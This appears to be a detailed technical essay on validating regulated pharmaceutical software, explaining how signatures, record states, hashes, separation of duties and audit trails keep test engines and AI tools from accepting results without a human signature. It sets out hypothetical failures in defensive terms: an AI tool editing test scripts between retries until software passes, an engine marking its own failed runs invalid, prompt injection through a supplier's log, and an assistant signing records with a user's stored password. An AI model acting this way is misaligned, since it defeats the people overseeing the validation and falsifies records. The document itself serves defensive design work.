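This is one run in structural engineering, and Tan designed the framework, approved the criteria and made the engineering judgements. The case shows that someone can follow the framework. It included no comparison with a manual process, so it doesn't show whether the framework catches more errors or saves time.

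Tan's audit of an earlier record of the same analysis may be more useful to validation teams. None of the 22 items it covered had all the evidence that its arrangement required. Some checks labelled in the record as formal or statistical verification were unrecorded human judgements. A company that sorts its own decisions should expect to find a few such judgements among the checks it has marked as passed.

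The stress results also suggest giving the test engine a third verdict besides pass and fail, for cases with too little evidence to support either. If the log for test 217 were missing, the engine should send the result to a person even if the final status was correct. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey on checking software requirements against the EU AI Act, similarly recommends requiring human approval when missing evidence, risk, uncertainty or impact exceeds a set threshold.

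### Signing single results or a whole set

Individual signatures are slow and may be weaker than a sound automatic check. A person who compares 400 pairs of numbers will probably miss a mismatch that the engine would catch. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them by reflex.

Tan works out when a sound check on AI-made work improves on the process it replaces. The gain in the share of correct outputs is

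P(E) × (*q* − *γ*)

where P(E) is the share of outputs that the check admits, *q* is the old process's error rate on those same cases, and *γ* is the chance that an admitted output satisfies the rule but not the requirement. Suppose the check admits 90% of outputs, people used to get 2% of those cases wrong, and the rule misses the requirement in 0.5%. The gain is 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35 percentage points. If the rule misses the requirement in 3% of cases, the automatic check makes things worse.

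The formula assumes a steady stream of similar cases and that rejected cases have outcomes no worse than before. Tan does not apply it to test verdicts, but the same comparison is a reasonable guide for them. It supports the objection for results like test 112, where the rule is simple and people mostly introduce slips. The objection is much less persuasive for test 217, where the rule was the weak point.

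The company can meet most of the objection by having a person sign the rule before the engine computes the individual verdicts, and sign the final set afterwards. Burugupalli and colleagues place approvals similarly for an agent that analyses disease data. People approve the research question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report, and the agent does the work in between. They caution that approving too early gives little control over what happens later, which is why a signature on the rule alone is not enough.

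Suppose 340 of the 388 passes are suitable for a set. The approver signs for those together and for the other 60 results one at a time, which takes about five hours plus the time to review the set. The company should assign tests to the set in advance, according to the four questions. A comment from the AI tool can then move a result from the set to individual review, but the tool can never add a result to the set. Test 217 would get individual review even without a comment from the tool.

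Signing a set of records together is still human acceptance if the approver signs after all the results exist, the list of records is fixed, and the approver can open any record and remove it from the set. Every record stays at "awaiting decision" until the approver signs. If the approver signs on Monday and the engine adds twelve results on Tuesday, nobody has accepted those twelve.

The signature should also stay linked to what the approver saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for approvals in AI workflows, points out that a log may preserve an approval's outcome without the evidence the person reviewed. A set signature should therefore identify a frozen copy of that evidence and the version of the rule.

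It becomes auto-acceptance when the signature comes first and a later pass is enough to change a record's status, even if a senior person signed the rule. Part 11 may well allow this for records that need no signature, and a company might defend it for results like test 112, but it should not describe the outcome as 340 human decisions. A set signature would also do little to justify testing an AI tool less because a person checks its output, which is the trade-off described in draft Annex 22.

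Several features of general-purpose AI agents can lead to auto-acceptance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes settings such as "always allow", which replace many decisions with a single grant at the start. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a middle tier in which an action goes ahead unless the user cancels it within a set time, such as 30 seconds. It also suggests that a system could learn from its user and stop asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is convenient for web searches, but in validation, a system whose approver had accepted 200 good results in a row would learn to accept the next result without asking.

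### Automatic rejection and repeated tests

An engine can usually reject a result without anyone's signature, because a wrong rejection only delays use of the record until someone investigates. Wrongly accepting a result is riskier, since other work may begin to rely on a fault. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* orders its rules accordingly. Rules that block an action come first and override all others, rules that allow low-risk actions come next, and a person decides the remaining cases.

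Blocking a new version can be unsafe. If that version corrects a fault that could harm patients, a mistaken block keeps the laboratory using the faulty version. A person therefore needs a way to overrule the engine by signing a deviation that explains why.

Automatic retries of failed tests create a harder problem. Suppose the company's improved rule for test 217 detects the two-second gap, but the gap appears in only half the runs. If the engine may run the test up to five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. If it then files only the last run, the approver sees a log with no failures and signs in good faith. The system technically has no auto-acceptance path, but the retries have almost guaranteed the outcome. An AI tool that can edit the script between runs is worse, because it can change the test until the software passes.

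Tan limited the AI model to three attempts at the wing-spar program. On the second and third, it would have received only the original prompt and a list of the checks it had failed. If all three attempts had failed, an engineer's own version would have had to pass the same checks. If that had failed too, the work would have stopped and the halt would have been recorded. In *ANASSA*, a design for AI agents that work with geographic data, Papantoniou and Hilton (2026) likewise want every failure recorded and retries limited, instead of "hidden free-form retries". They have not tested the design's performance, and neither source deals with medicines, but a validation team can limit retries and record every failure with little extra work.

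The company also has to decide which runs count. One of Tan's runs failed because of a wrong file path, before the AI-written program had started. Tan recorded it as invalid and did not count it as an attempt. That was reasonable, but the same label could be used to hide a real failure. If the engine could mark runs as invalid, it could remove its own failures from the count, so a person should sign for each invalid run and give the reason.

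Burugupalli and colleagues propose that the decision record list material failed tests and explain how they affected the judgement. For the 400 tests, the company can show the number of runs beside each result and remove from the set any result that passed only after a failure, so that the approver has to read both logs before signing.

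## Making the signature the only way to accept a result

Retry limits and individual review protect a decision only if the validation platform cannot mark a result as accepted without a signature. A workable design gives each test record a fixed set of states and a fixed list of moves between them, with only one move into "accepted", which requires the signature.

### Five states and one way in

| State | What the record holds | What can happen next |
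|---|---|---|
| Draft | An approved test script with no result | The test engine runs the script |
| Executed | The result, logs, screenshots and the engine's verdict | The tester submits the file for a decision, or the engine rejects it under an approved rule |
| Under review (shown to users as "awaiting decision") | The full file, with any deviations and the AI tool's advice | The approver accepts or rejects it |
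| Accepted | The full file and a valid signature | Any later change returns it to "under review" |
| Rejected | The full file and the reason | Nothing; a rerun starts a new, linked record |

The verdict and the status are separate fields. The engine writes "pass" or "fail" in the verdict field and can never write "accepted" in the status field. The platform must not calculate one from the other. The AI tool writes only its comment and does not change either field.

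Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, proposes a similar design for banks that check their credit-risk models. The workflow is a fixed state machine, meaning software with a set list of states and permitted moves between them. AI agents may propose findings, requests and tests, but may not record a severity rating, an approval or a closure. Ahmadi Achachlouei has specified this enforcement but not built it, so the paper supports the design's logic but offers no evidence of how it performs.

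Part 11 does not prescribe any particular states. Section 11.10(f) requires system checks that enforce the permitted order of steps, "as appropriate". In the preamble to the 1997 rule, the FDA explained that the checks should stop steps, including signings, from happening outside the order the organisation has set. Some commenters wanted to limit the checks to critical steps, but the FDA refused because even a non-critical step may have to happen at the right time. It also added the word "system" to the clause to make clear that the computer does the checking.

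### The acceptance condition

The move from "under review" to "accepted" can be written as a short piece of pseudocode:

```
accept(record, signer, signature):
  lock the record
  require record.status = "under review"
  require signer is an identified person with an active account
  require signer has just authenticated for this signature
  require signer has authority to approve this record now
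  require record.version = signature.version
      and hash(record.content) = signature.content_hash
  require signature.meaning = "I accept this result"
  store signature, set status to "accepted", write audit entry
  if anything fails: undo all of it; status stays "under review"
```

The list includes neither the engine's pass nor the AI tool's recommendation, which are both evidence for the signer to weigh. The company can add requirements, such as having no open major deviation, because an extra requirement can only block an acceptance. It must not add an alternative, because even one "or", such as "or the record has waited 72 hours", would let the system accept a result without a signature.

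The signer must be an individual human being. The wording of Part 11, in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), suggests this, and the preamble makes it explicit. When a commenter asked for signatures that belong to organisations, the FDA answered that electronic signatures are "those of individual human beings and not organizations", and it changed "person" to "individual" in the definition for that reason. The preamble is not binding as the regulation is, but it is good evidence of what the FDA meant.

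The platform checks that the account belongs to someone whose identity the company has verified, and it rejects all service accounts. It cannot verify who is actually using the account, so an AI agent acting under a person's login would pass this check. The company therefore needs other ways to prevent agents from using people's logins.

The FDA allows a deputy to sign while the approver is away if the deputy uses their own signature and the record shows in what capacity they signed. Supervisors may overrule their staff on similar terms. The FDA would treat replacing a subordinate's signature with the supervisor's as falsification, so the platform should keep the original signature and record the supervisor's decision as a separate signed entry.

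The platform should check a signer's authority for each record at the moment of signing. If it checked only at login, someone who lost the role at noon could keep approving results all afternoon. For test 217, the platform would check that the signer is an approver for the laboratory system, has current training and did not run the test. Section 11.10(g) requires authority checks. A commenter asked the FDA to add "as appropriate" to the requirement, but the agency declined and called these checks "one of the most fundamental measures" for keeping records trustworthy.

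The version and hash requirements tie the signature to what the approver saw. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The platform calculates one hash when it displays the file and another when the approver signs. Suppose the approver opens test 217 at 10:02, the engine attaches a corrected log at 10:05, and the approver signs at 10:06. The hashes differ, so the platform rejects the signature and shows the new log, which the approver has not yet seen.

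The last requirement is a stated meaning. Under section 11.50, a signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means. A commenter objected that this would not prevent inaccurate entries. The FDA agreed that the requirement was not intended to prevent them, and said its purpose was to document who signed, when, and what the signature meant. A single word such as "approval" satisfies the section, but a fuller statement is safer in a validation file because the tester also signs, and the platform must distinguish "I ran this test" from "I accept this result".

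### Where the platform makes the check

If only the approver's screen enforces these conditions, for example by keeping the "Accept" button grey until the approver enters a password, other software can still mark a result as accepted without a signature. The screen sends requests to a service, the program that applies the company's rules and writes to a database. The test engine and the AI tool send their requests straight to that service. The engine's account can therefore send the instruction "set test 217 to accepted", and the service will carry it out.

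The service should therefore check the acceptance condition itself and reject any other request to set a record to "accepted". Administrators' repair scripts and bulk imports often bypass the service and write directly to the database, so the database should also refuse to store "accepted" unless a valid signature exists for the record's current version and hash. The accounts that the engine, the AI tool and the import program use should also have no permission to write to the status field.

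The service should also save the signature, the new status and the audit entry in one transaction, so that either all three are saved or none is. If it saved them one at a time, a crash could leave an accepted record without a signature. The service should also lock the record, because otherwise another program could change the log between the hash comparison and the change of status.

Ahmadi Achachlouei likewise places permissions, approvals, hash checks and recovery from failed writes at the service boundary, and adds that watching agents follow the rules cannot show that these controls work. If the AI tool has never tried to accept a result, the company does not yet know whether the platform would stop it.

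Someone with full control of the database could still remove the rule or invent a signature. Section 11.70 requires a link between each signature and its record that prevents anyone from cutting out the signature or copying it elsewhere to falsify a record, but only "by ordinary means". The FDA set that limit because, as it conceded in 1997, determined people may defeat any safeguard. It still insisted on a technical link, because people can get around a written procedure more easily. To expose tampering by an administrator, the company can have a separate system compare accepted records with valid signatures every night.

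### Signing many records in one session

In the example, the approver signs once for a set of 340 results and once for each of the other 60, making 61 signatures. Part 11 and the draft Annex 11 treat such a session differently.

| Question | Part 11 | Draft Annex 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Which signatures do the rules cover? | Under section 11.50, all signatures on covered records, even voluntary ones | Those in processes where manufacturing rules require a signature |
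| What does the first signature need? | All components, such as user name and password | Full re-authentication, at least as secure as login |
| What do later signatures need? | At least one component that only the signer can use | A password or biometrics, if they follow "in immediate sequence" |
| When must the signer start again? | When the continuous period of controlled access ends | When the sequence is no longer immediate; the draft does not define this |
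| Can one signature cover several records? | Other regulations decide | Not addressed |

Under Part 11, logging in can count as the first signing. In the preamble, the FDA described someone who logs on with all signature components and then enters only a password for each signature. It was worried that someone else might sign if the signer left the desk, so it expected the signer to stay close to the workstation, the system to log out an idle user after a short time, and the password to be known only to its owner. Section 11.200(a)(3) adds that nobody should be able to use another person's signature without a second person's collaboration. An administrator who can set the approver's password and then log in with it could sign as the approver without anyone else's help, so the platform should let only the approver choose that password.

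The PIC/S draft would not let the signer rely on the earlier login, and it rules out a PIN or a smart card alone, even for later signatures. This is stricter than Part 11, but the phrase "in immediate sequence" would create more work for careful approvers. An approver who reads each log for five minutes before signing is arguably not signing in immediate sequence and would have to re-authenticate fully every time, while one who signs 60 results without opening them would need only a password after the first.

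In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) proposed simpler wording that would remove the odd effect. The first signature would require full authentication, and each later one "in the same session" would require a password or biometrics. ISPE's general objection was that the section contained technical detail that would soon be out of date.

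A company that has to satisfy both sets of rules can require full authentication for every signature. If each authentication takes 15 seconds, 61 signatures take about a quarter of an hour, which is short compared with the five hours of individual review.

Neither text directly addresses one signature that accepts 340 results. The closest authority is the FDA's answer to a commenter whose laboratory staff entered groups of test results under one signing. The FDA said that Part 11 does not determine which records need a signature, and that the drug manufacturing rules allow one signature to show that a person performed a group of tests, provided the record makes clear that the signature covers all of them. Performing tests is not the same as accepting their results, so the answer supports set signatures only by analogy, but the condition is sensible to adopt. The approver should sign a list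 that gives the number, version and hash of every record in the set.

Because the draft has a narrower scope and no rule clearly requires a signature on each software test result, a company could argue that these requirements do not apply to its validation platform. It would gain little, since the requirements are reasonable for any signature it intends to rely on.

### The signed record for test 217

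The second run of test 217 might produce the following record. All the entries are invented, including the shortened hash.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Test 217, run 2; follows run 1, rejected |
| Version | 4 |
| Content hash | 9c41…e7b0 |
| Engine verdict | Pass |
| AI advice as shown | "The log contains no 'released' status. Recommend acceptance." |
| Model version | Release 3.2; advice received at 14:31:08 |
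| Signer | Joan Pritchard (jpritchard), quality approver |
| Time of signature | November 17, 2026, 14:52:10, UTC−5 |
| Meaning | I accept this result |
| Response to the advice | Agrees |
| Reason | "Measurement stayed at 'held' throughout. The corrected setting closed the gap found in run 1." |

Part 11 requires the signer's printed name, the time of signing and the meaning of the signature. The FDA rejected a suggestion that a user name could replace the printed name, partly because the full name reminds signers of the importance of signing. It also specified that the time should be the signer's local time. The draft Annex 11 would require both the full name and the user name, with the role and time zone where they apply.

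Neither text requires the fields about the AI tool, but these fields let the company show what advice the approver had and count how often approvers depart from it. The platform should save the exact words shown on the screen, because the tool may give different advice if someone asks again. In the record of run 1, the approver's response is "Disagrees", and the reason given is that another system could have collected the measurement within two seconds. Without that entry, an inspector would see a recommendation to accept beside a rejection and have to guess why.

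The hash should cover everything the approver relied on: the script, the values it entered, the logs and screenshots, the verdict, the deviations and the AI advice. It must leave out the status and the signature, because signing changes both and the hash would no longer match. The platform must also convert the content to one fixed format before calculating the hash. Otherwise, a database upgrade that changes how dates are stored could make every archived record appear altered.

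### When a signed record changes

Suppose that in January someone with editing rights opens run 2 and changes the purity value that the script entered from 94.2% to 95.2%. The lower limit is 95.0%, so the measurement is now within its limits, and the test no longer shows that the system holds an out-of-limits measurement.

The platform saves the edit as version 5 and calculates a new hash, say 03da…5f12. Joan Pritchard's signature is tied to version 4 and its hash, 9c41…e7b0, so it doesn't match the new version. The platform shows the record as unsigned, returns it to "under review" and alerts the approver. Version 4 and its signature stay in the history, where anyone can see what Pritchard accepted.

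If the editor then changes the value back, the content has its old hash again, but the record is now version 6 and still unsigned. The editor has changed the record twice since it was signed, and the approver should find out why before signing again. The acceptance condition therefore checks the version as well as the hash.

For a set signature, the platform compares each record with its line in the signed list. If one of the 340 records changes, only that record returns to review. If someone adds or removes a line, the hash of the list no longer matches, and the signature fails for the whole set.

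The platform must also protect the signed hash. An editor who can change both the record and the hash can make them match again, and so can badly designed software. Ahmadi Achachlouei found this kind of fault in an early version of the test pack for the banking design. Its verifier silently repaired a case file after tampering, and the pack still passed all 41 of its checks. A platform that updates the signed hash whenever someone saves the record has the same fault.

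Part 11 does not expressly require any of this. Section 11.10(a) requires a system that can detect altered records, and section 11.10(e) requires that changes leave earlier entries visible. The FDA explained that section 11.70 does not require unalterable storage. A company would therefore have an argument, though a weak one, for keeping the old signature on an amended record as long as the audit trail shows the amendment. The argument is weak because a signature on text the signer never saw is hard to tell apart from one that somebody copied there.

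The draft Annex 11 would require the company either to prevent any changes to a signed record or to make a modified record clearly appear as unsigned. For a paper signature on an electronic record, the draft suggests printing the record's hash on the signature page. ISPE's shorter wording keeps the secure link between signature and record but drops the sentence about modified records.

The final text of Annex 11 may differ. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on it but still had to review them in detail. The target date for both Annex 11 and Annex 22 is the end of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*.

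A company does not have to wait, because PIC/S (2021) already takes the stricter view in its data integrity guidance for inspectors. Under this guidance, any change to signed data should invalidate the signature until someone has reviewed the data and signed again. The platform can store later notes beside the signed content instead of inside it, so that small additions do not cause constant re-signing.

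Changes to the platform can also affect existing signatures. validfor's *GxP Electronic Signatures* recommends assessing this effect when a company changes its user roles, workflow states or signature meanings. For example, if an update renamed "reviewed" to "approved", old signatures could appear to record approvals that the signers never gave.

### Logging what software does

The rules on audit trails do not clearly cover changes made by AI tools, which matters once software does much of the work. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, time-stamped log of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete records. The draft Annex 11 would require systems to log "all manual user interactions". An AI tool that changes a deviation from major to minor is not obviously an operator, and its change is not manual.

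The FDA deliberately limited the clause to operators. Its proposed rule would have covered every operation that wrote to a file, but companies objected that this would include temporary files and other background activity. The FDA agreed to narrow the wording. It explained that its main concern "at this time" was the integrity of human actions, and that it would propose changes if experience showed a need to log what devices do. The clause still has the 1997 wording.

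An inspector could reply that a person started the software, so its actions belong to that person. The 2021 PIC/S guidance partly supports this, since it calls for a log of "all manually initiated processes" that involve critical data. That would probably cover a test run started by a tester, but not a scheduled one. The guidance also calls for a log of actions that create, modify or delete records, without limiting them to operators. The draft Annex 11 has a similar mismatch, because its glossary defines an audit trail broadly enough to include changes by software. A company could defend either reading, so it has good reason not to depend on one.

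In Test 217, the laboratory system, not the analyst, changed the measurement's status from "released" to "held". A log of manual interactions could have recorded only the analyst's attempt to release it, not the two-second gap.

The company should therefore write its own requirement that the platform log every creation, change and deletion of a validation record, whichever account makes it. Each entry needs the old and new values, the time and the account. For a change by software, it also needs the program's version and what triggered the change, such as a schedule, a rule or a person's request. The draft would have the system ask users why they changed a value, but software cannot usefully answer that question, so the trigger has to serve as the reason. The log should also include refused attempts, because an engine that repeatedly attempts to accept results has a fault even if the platform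 stops it every time.

In the example, the log also has to show fractions of a second, because another system collects measurements every second. The FDA did not set a unit of time and asked only for one that was meaningful for documenting human actions, so minutes might be enough for a signature.

ISPE wanted to limit the draft's audit trail to data and log changes to settings and access rights separately, arguing that those changes do not belong to the history of any particular record. But an access change can allow the engine to accept results automatically. If an administrator gives the engine's account permission to approve on Monday and removes it on Tuesday, the history of test 217 may look normal. Whoever investigates an acceptance needs to see the audit trail and the access log together.

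In the US, the FDA also exercises enforcement discretion over the audit trail clause, section 11.10(e), so the company's own requirement matters more than the clause's wording.

### Common design faults

Most auto-acceptance paths start as conveniences. Each leaves a pattern in the records that the company can look for, besides testing the platform directly.

| Fault | Symptom | Correction |
|---|---|---|
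| Writable status field | Accepted records without signatures, often hundreds in the same second | Only the acceptance function can write "accepted" |
| Time-out that defaults to accept | Acceptances exactly 72 hours after submission, including at night | An overdue record stays under review and goes to another approver |
| Confidence threshold that skips review | No human signer on any record above a certain AI score | A score can add a review but never remove one |
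| Import that carries status | Records accepted before they existed on the platform | Imported results arrive as "executed" |
| Failed write treated as approval | Unsigned acceptances during an outage of the signature service | A failed signing leaves the record under review |
| Signature that survives an edit | Last change later than the signature | Any change creates an unsigned version |

The writable status field is usually left over from platform setup, when an administrator needed a quick way to correct test data. It can go unnoticed for years because approvers never use it. An engine or AI tool that connects through the same interface may then be able to write to it.

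With a confidence threshold, the platform accepts every recommendation that the AI tool scores above, for example, 0.95, so that people can concentrate on doubtful cases. This is harder to argue against because it looks like a quality control, but the score is part of the tool's own output. In run 1 of test 217, the tool could have been 98% confident that the two-second gap was a display delay. Nobody checks the records above the threshold, so the company would not learn how often the tool is wrong about them.

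When a supplier has already tested the software, its file may mark 150 results as "accepted". If the platform copies that word into its own status field on import, the results appear accepted without the company's signature. Under the draft Annex 11, a company may use a supplier's validation documents but remains fully accountable and should carefully review and authorise them. The platform can keep the supplier's status as information and start the company's own status at "executed". Records that the company's own approvers signed on a previous platform can move to a read-only archive with their original signatures, and nobody needs to accept them again.

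The easiest fault to create by accident is accepting a result after the signature write has failed. For example, the approver enters a password, the signature service does not respond within 30 seconds, and the workflow program continues anyway and sets the record to "accepted". In the banking design, Ahmadi Achachlouei specifies that a failed write "stays pending instead of becoming an approval". The approver may also press the button again without knowing whether the first attempt worked. If each signing request has its own number, the platform can recognise the repeat and store only one signature.

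## Dividing the duties between people, engines and AI tools

The platform rejects Joan Pritchard's signature on test 217 if she ran the test. But she could have shaped the result in other ways, such as writing the script, replacing a log or changing the prompt of the AI tool that recommends acceptance. A company that wants a second person's judgement has to decide which kinds of involvement disqualify an approver, and which rights to give the software.

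### Where the principle comes from

Separation of duties began in accounting. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) illustrates it with a payment by check. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the check. No one has the authority to complete all three steps alone, so a fraudulent payment would require all three people.

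*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) traces separation of duty in computing to a 1973 remark that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. In 1987 Clark and Wilson made it one of two main defences against fraud and error in their security policy for commercial data. They divided each process into steps and gave each step to a different person. Whoever certified a program that changed data could not run it. But their model did not record who certified each program, so an administrator had to remember that rule and enforce it by hand. A validation platform has the same gap if it does not record who approved the AI tool's prompt.

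In validation, honest error is usually a bigger worry than fraud, and dividing duties protects against it less well. When duties are divided, two people have to conspire to commit fraud, but two people or two AI tools can share a misunderstanding without ever communicating.

### Rules about roles and rules about records

Most business software controls access through roles. The system gives permissions to a role, such as "tester", and people get them only by holding that role. NIST, the US standards institute, dates the formal model to a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn, which already included constraints for separation of duties.

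The simplest constraint is a fixed rule that nobody may hold the tester and approver roles at the same time. An administrator can check it by comparing two lists. Simon and Zurko consider it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to hold both roles. The rule can also fail when someone changes roles. If a tester runs test 217 on Monday and the company replaces their tester role with the approver role on Thursday, they can accept their own test without ever having held both roles at once.

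The alternative is a rule that the system checks for each record. In Sandhu's example, a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue checks for others, but never both for the same voucher. A supervisor may stand in for an absent clerk, but then cannot approve that voucher.

Simon and Zurko distinguish several versions of the per-record rule, and the choice matters. Their most flexible version forbids anyone to perform all the steps of a task on the same item. That is too loose for validation, because one person could write the script for test 217, let a colleague run it and then accept the result. A stricter version forbids anyone to act twice on the same item, but it would stop a tester from running a test and then filing it. The company can apply the strict version to the accepting signature alone:

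```
accept requires: person(signer) is not in contributors(record)
```

The contributors are everyone who wrote or changed the script or its expected result, started the run, edited the evidence, or set the prompt and thresholds of the AI tool that commented. Deciding on an earlier run does not count as a contribution, so the approver who refused run 1 may still judge run 2.

The function person() maps an account to the person who uses it. Simon and Zurko insist on this step because a company has to divide duties between people, and one person may have several logins. For a service account, the function should return the person who started or scheduled the work.

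Clark and Wilson thought per-record rules were so difficult that systems should offer them only as an option. Sandhu disagreed and proposed storing the relevant history inside each record, since a voucher passes through at most a dozen steps. The same is true of a test record. If it holds the contributors' names, the platform does not have to search the audit trail each time someone signs.

Sandhu also extends the rule to related records, so that a supervisor who opened an account cannot approve checks for it. In test 217, the person in the supervisor's position is whoever approved the expected result, which covered only the final status. To reject the first run, that person would have had to find a gap in an expected result they had already approved. A company with two approvers should give such a test result to the one who did not approve the expected result. The choice of approver hardly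 matters for test 112, the staffing report.

One of Sandhu's suggestions does not suit validation. If a supervisor has prepared a voucher and no other supervisor is free to approve it, the system could put a clerk's name on the finished step in place of the supervisor's. In a validation file, this would list someone as the tester who did not run the test. Sandhu's other remedy, repeating the step, is safer and adds little work when an engine can rerun the test in minutes.

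### The narrower meaning in the European draft

Clause 11.10 of PIC/S's draft Annex 11 uses "segregation of duties" in a much narrower sense, to mean only that people involved in the regulated work do not have administrative privileges. A trade commentary, *Annex 11 Draft*, also describes it as separating administrator rights from user rights. The clause does not address whether testers may approve their own tests. According to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, the current annex does not mention segregation of duties.

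Clause 12.6 of the draft is closer to the wider principle because it calls for people not directly involved in an activity to review its audit trail, although reviewing an audit trail is different from accepting a result.

Part 11 does not use the term either. Its authority checks enforce whatever division of duties the company has chosen. Part 11 also requires that misusing someone else's signature take at least two people, but this protects only the signature, not the evidence behind it. Under these two texts, a company could let testers accept their own results. The reason to forbid this is that a tester who has misread a requirement will probably misread the result in the same way.

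### Who may do what

This table divides the rights for the 400 tests. "Propose" means to write something that has no effect until someone else acts on it.

| Party | May read | May propose | May change | May sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Scripts, results and AI comments | Deviations; that a run was invalid | Own notes and attachments, until submission | "I ran this test" |
| Approver | The whole file and its audit trail | More tests; changes to the AI prompt | Status and deviation rating, by signing | "I accept this result", if not a contributor |
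| Administrator | Accounts, settings and access logs | Changes to settings | Accounts and roles, once someone else has approved the change | Nothing in a validation file |
| Test engine account | Approved scripts and the system under test | Nothing | Results, logs and verdicts; status to "rejected" under an approved rule | Nothing |
| AI service account | The file under review | Comments, recommendations and deviation ratings | Nothing | Nothing |
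| Owner of the AI prompts and thresholds | AI comments and approvers' responses to them | New prompts, thresholds and model versions | The live configuration, once someone else has approved the change | The change request, as its author |

The tester cannot edit the engine's log, because anyone who can edit a log can make it show any result. The approver cannot edit evidence either. If a screenshot is missing, the approver sends the file back, because adding it would make the approver a contributor to the evidence.

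The administrator can create approver accounts, so they must not test or approve the software, and they may grant roles only when someone else requests it. Otherwise, an administrator who tested the software could create an approver account, use it to accept the results and then remove it. PIC/S's draft also allows only an administrator who is not involved in the regulated work to change audit trail settings or the system clock.

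The engine cannot change a script or an expected result. If it had that right, it could make any run pass, because it would set the standard it measures against.

The AI tool does not write verdicts because the approver needs the engine's verdict as a separate check on the tool's advice. This restriction is also a security measure. Ahmadi Achachlouei warns that text supplied by a system's developers can carry hidden instructions to the AI that reviews it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. For example, a supplier's log might contain an instruction to recommend acceptance. If the tool can only comment, the attack produces a bad comment, which the approver can still reject.

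The AI tool also needs an account separate from the engine's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent is riskier than ordinary software with a service account, because it chooses its actions while running, based on inputs its developer never saw, and can hand work to other agents. If the AI tool shared the engine's account, it would gain the engine's permission to write verdicts.

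The person who owns the prompts and thresholds cannot accept results that the tool has commented on. Someone else also approves each configuration change, because one new threshold could remove hundreds of warnings. The company can later write a negative test for each of these restrictions.

### An agent under a person's login

The table covers an AI tool that logs in under its own account. An AI assistant in Pritchard's browser would have her rights. If she asked it to "clear the queue" before a deadline, it could open the 60 files that need individual review, write a plausible reason for each, and sign them with the password stored in her browser. Part 11 forbids this, but the platform cannot distinguish the assistant's signatures from Pritchard's own.

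*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's login, nobody can tell from later logs which actions were the agent's and which were the person's. The per-record rule then fails too. If Pritchard's assistant had attached evidence under a tester's login, the platform would list the tester as the contributor and let Pritchard sign.

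*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a credential that names both the person and the agent, so that the log records who authorised an action and which agent carried it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that the credential also limit the agent to a named task and a set of tools, and expire at a set time. Pritchard's assistant could then search the files for her without being able to sign. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, requires that the credentials an agent uses not be enough to approve high-risk changes.

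*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that agents' credentials be time-limited and that agents be unable to pass them on. It recommends that organisations deploying agents reconfirm an agent's identity when its underlying model changes. In validation, a new model version should therefore not inherit the old one's account without a new identity check.

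These measures help only if the agent uses the credential it was given. If an assistant types Pritchard's stored password into the signing window, the signature looks the same as one she made herself. Signing should therefore require both the password and something that software on her computer cannot supply, such as a fingerprint or a touch on a physical key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the login details and the agent never sees them, which would suit the assistant's work other than signing. A person who deliberately helps an agent to sign can still get around these controls, and the company then has to rely on its accountability policy.

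### When the approver configures the adviser

An approver who has read 200 comments on harmless display delays may want the AI tool to stop making them. Suppose Pritchard adds this to its prompt: "Ignore status changes that last less than five seconds." In the next version of the laboratory system, the two-second gap returns. The engine checks only the final status and computes a pass, and the tool recommends acceptance. Pritchard sees two favourable signals, but the tool recommended acceptance because she had told it to ignore such gaps.

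The approver often knows best which comments are useless, so the company should let approvers help improve the tool. Pritchard can propose the change, the owner can write it, and a third person can approve it after trying it on old files, including run 1 of test 217.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) enforces a similar rule for the documents that AI agents consult, including prompts. In its "governed" mode, a new document is a draft that agents cannot use until a reviewer publishes it. Reviewers cannot publish a version they wrote themselves, however senior they are. As on the validation platform, the service makes this check, not the user interface.

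The rule fits prompts and thresholds well, but a person with two email addresses might get past it, because Sulpovar and colleagues typically identify people by address and leave impersonation to other controls. Their experiments measured how reliably the system selects current documents, not whether the approval rule improves what people publish.

Thresholds need as much protection as prompts, because they can determine which cases reach a person. According to Bhandari's column in Pharmaceutical Online, draft Annex 22 makes a subject-matter expert responsible for setting and approving the acceptance criteria before the model is tested. After that, it would make little sense to let one approver change the threshold when the workload is heavy.

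Sandhu argued in 1990 that when programs make the decisions, duties should still be separated, but between the people who write, maintain and install the programs. No single programmer should be able to change all three steps of preparing, approving and issuing a payment. Sandhu was replying to people who argued that one program could perform all three steps, as long as its programmer did not use it.

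### When one model does several jobs

If a company uses one AI model to write the test scripts, evaluate the results and summarise them for the approver, the three outputs can agree because they rest on the same misreading of a requirement. For example, the model might interpret the requirement behind test 217 as "an out-of-limit measurement must end up on hold". It would then write a script that checks the final status, pass the result and report that all release controls work.

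Assigning the jobs to different agents does not automatically solve this. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some industry guidance recommends having one agent prepare a transaction and another validate it. The paper also quotes the objection that people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other". A second agent can be a useful check but does not replace the approver.

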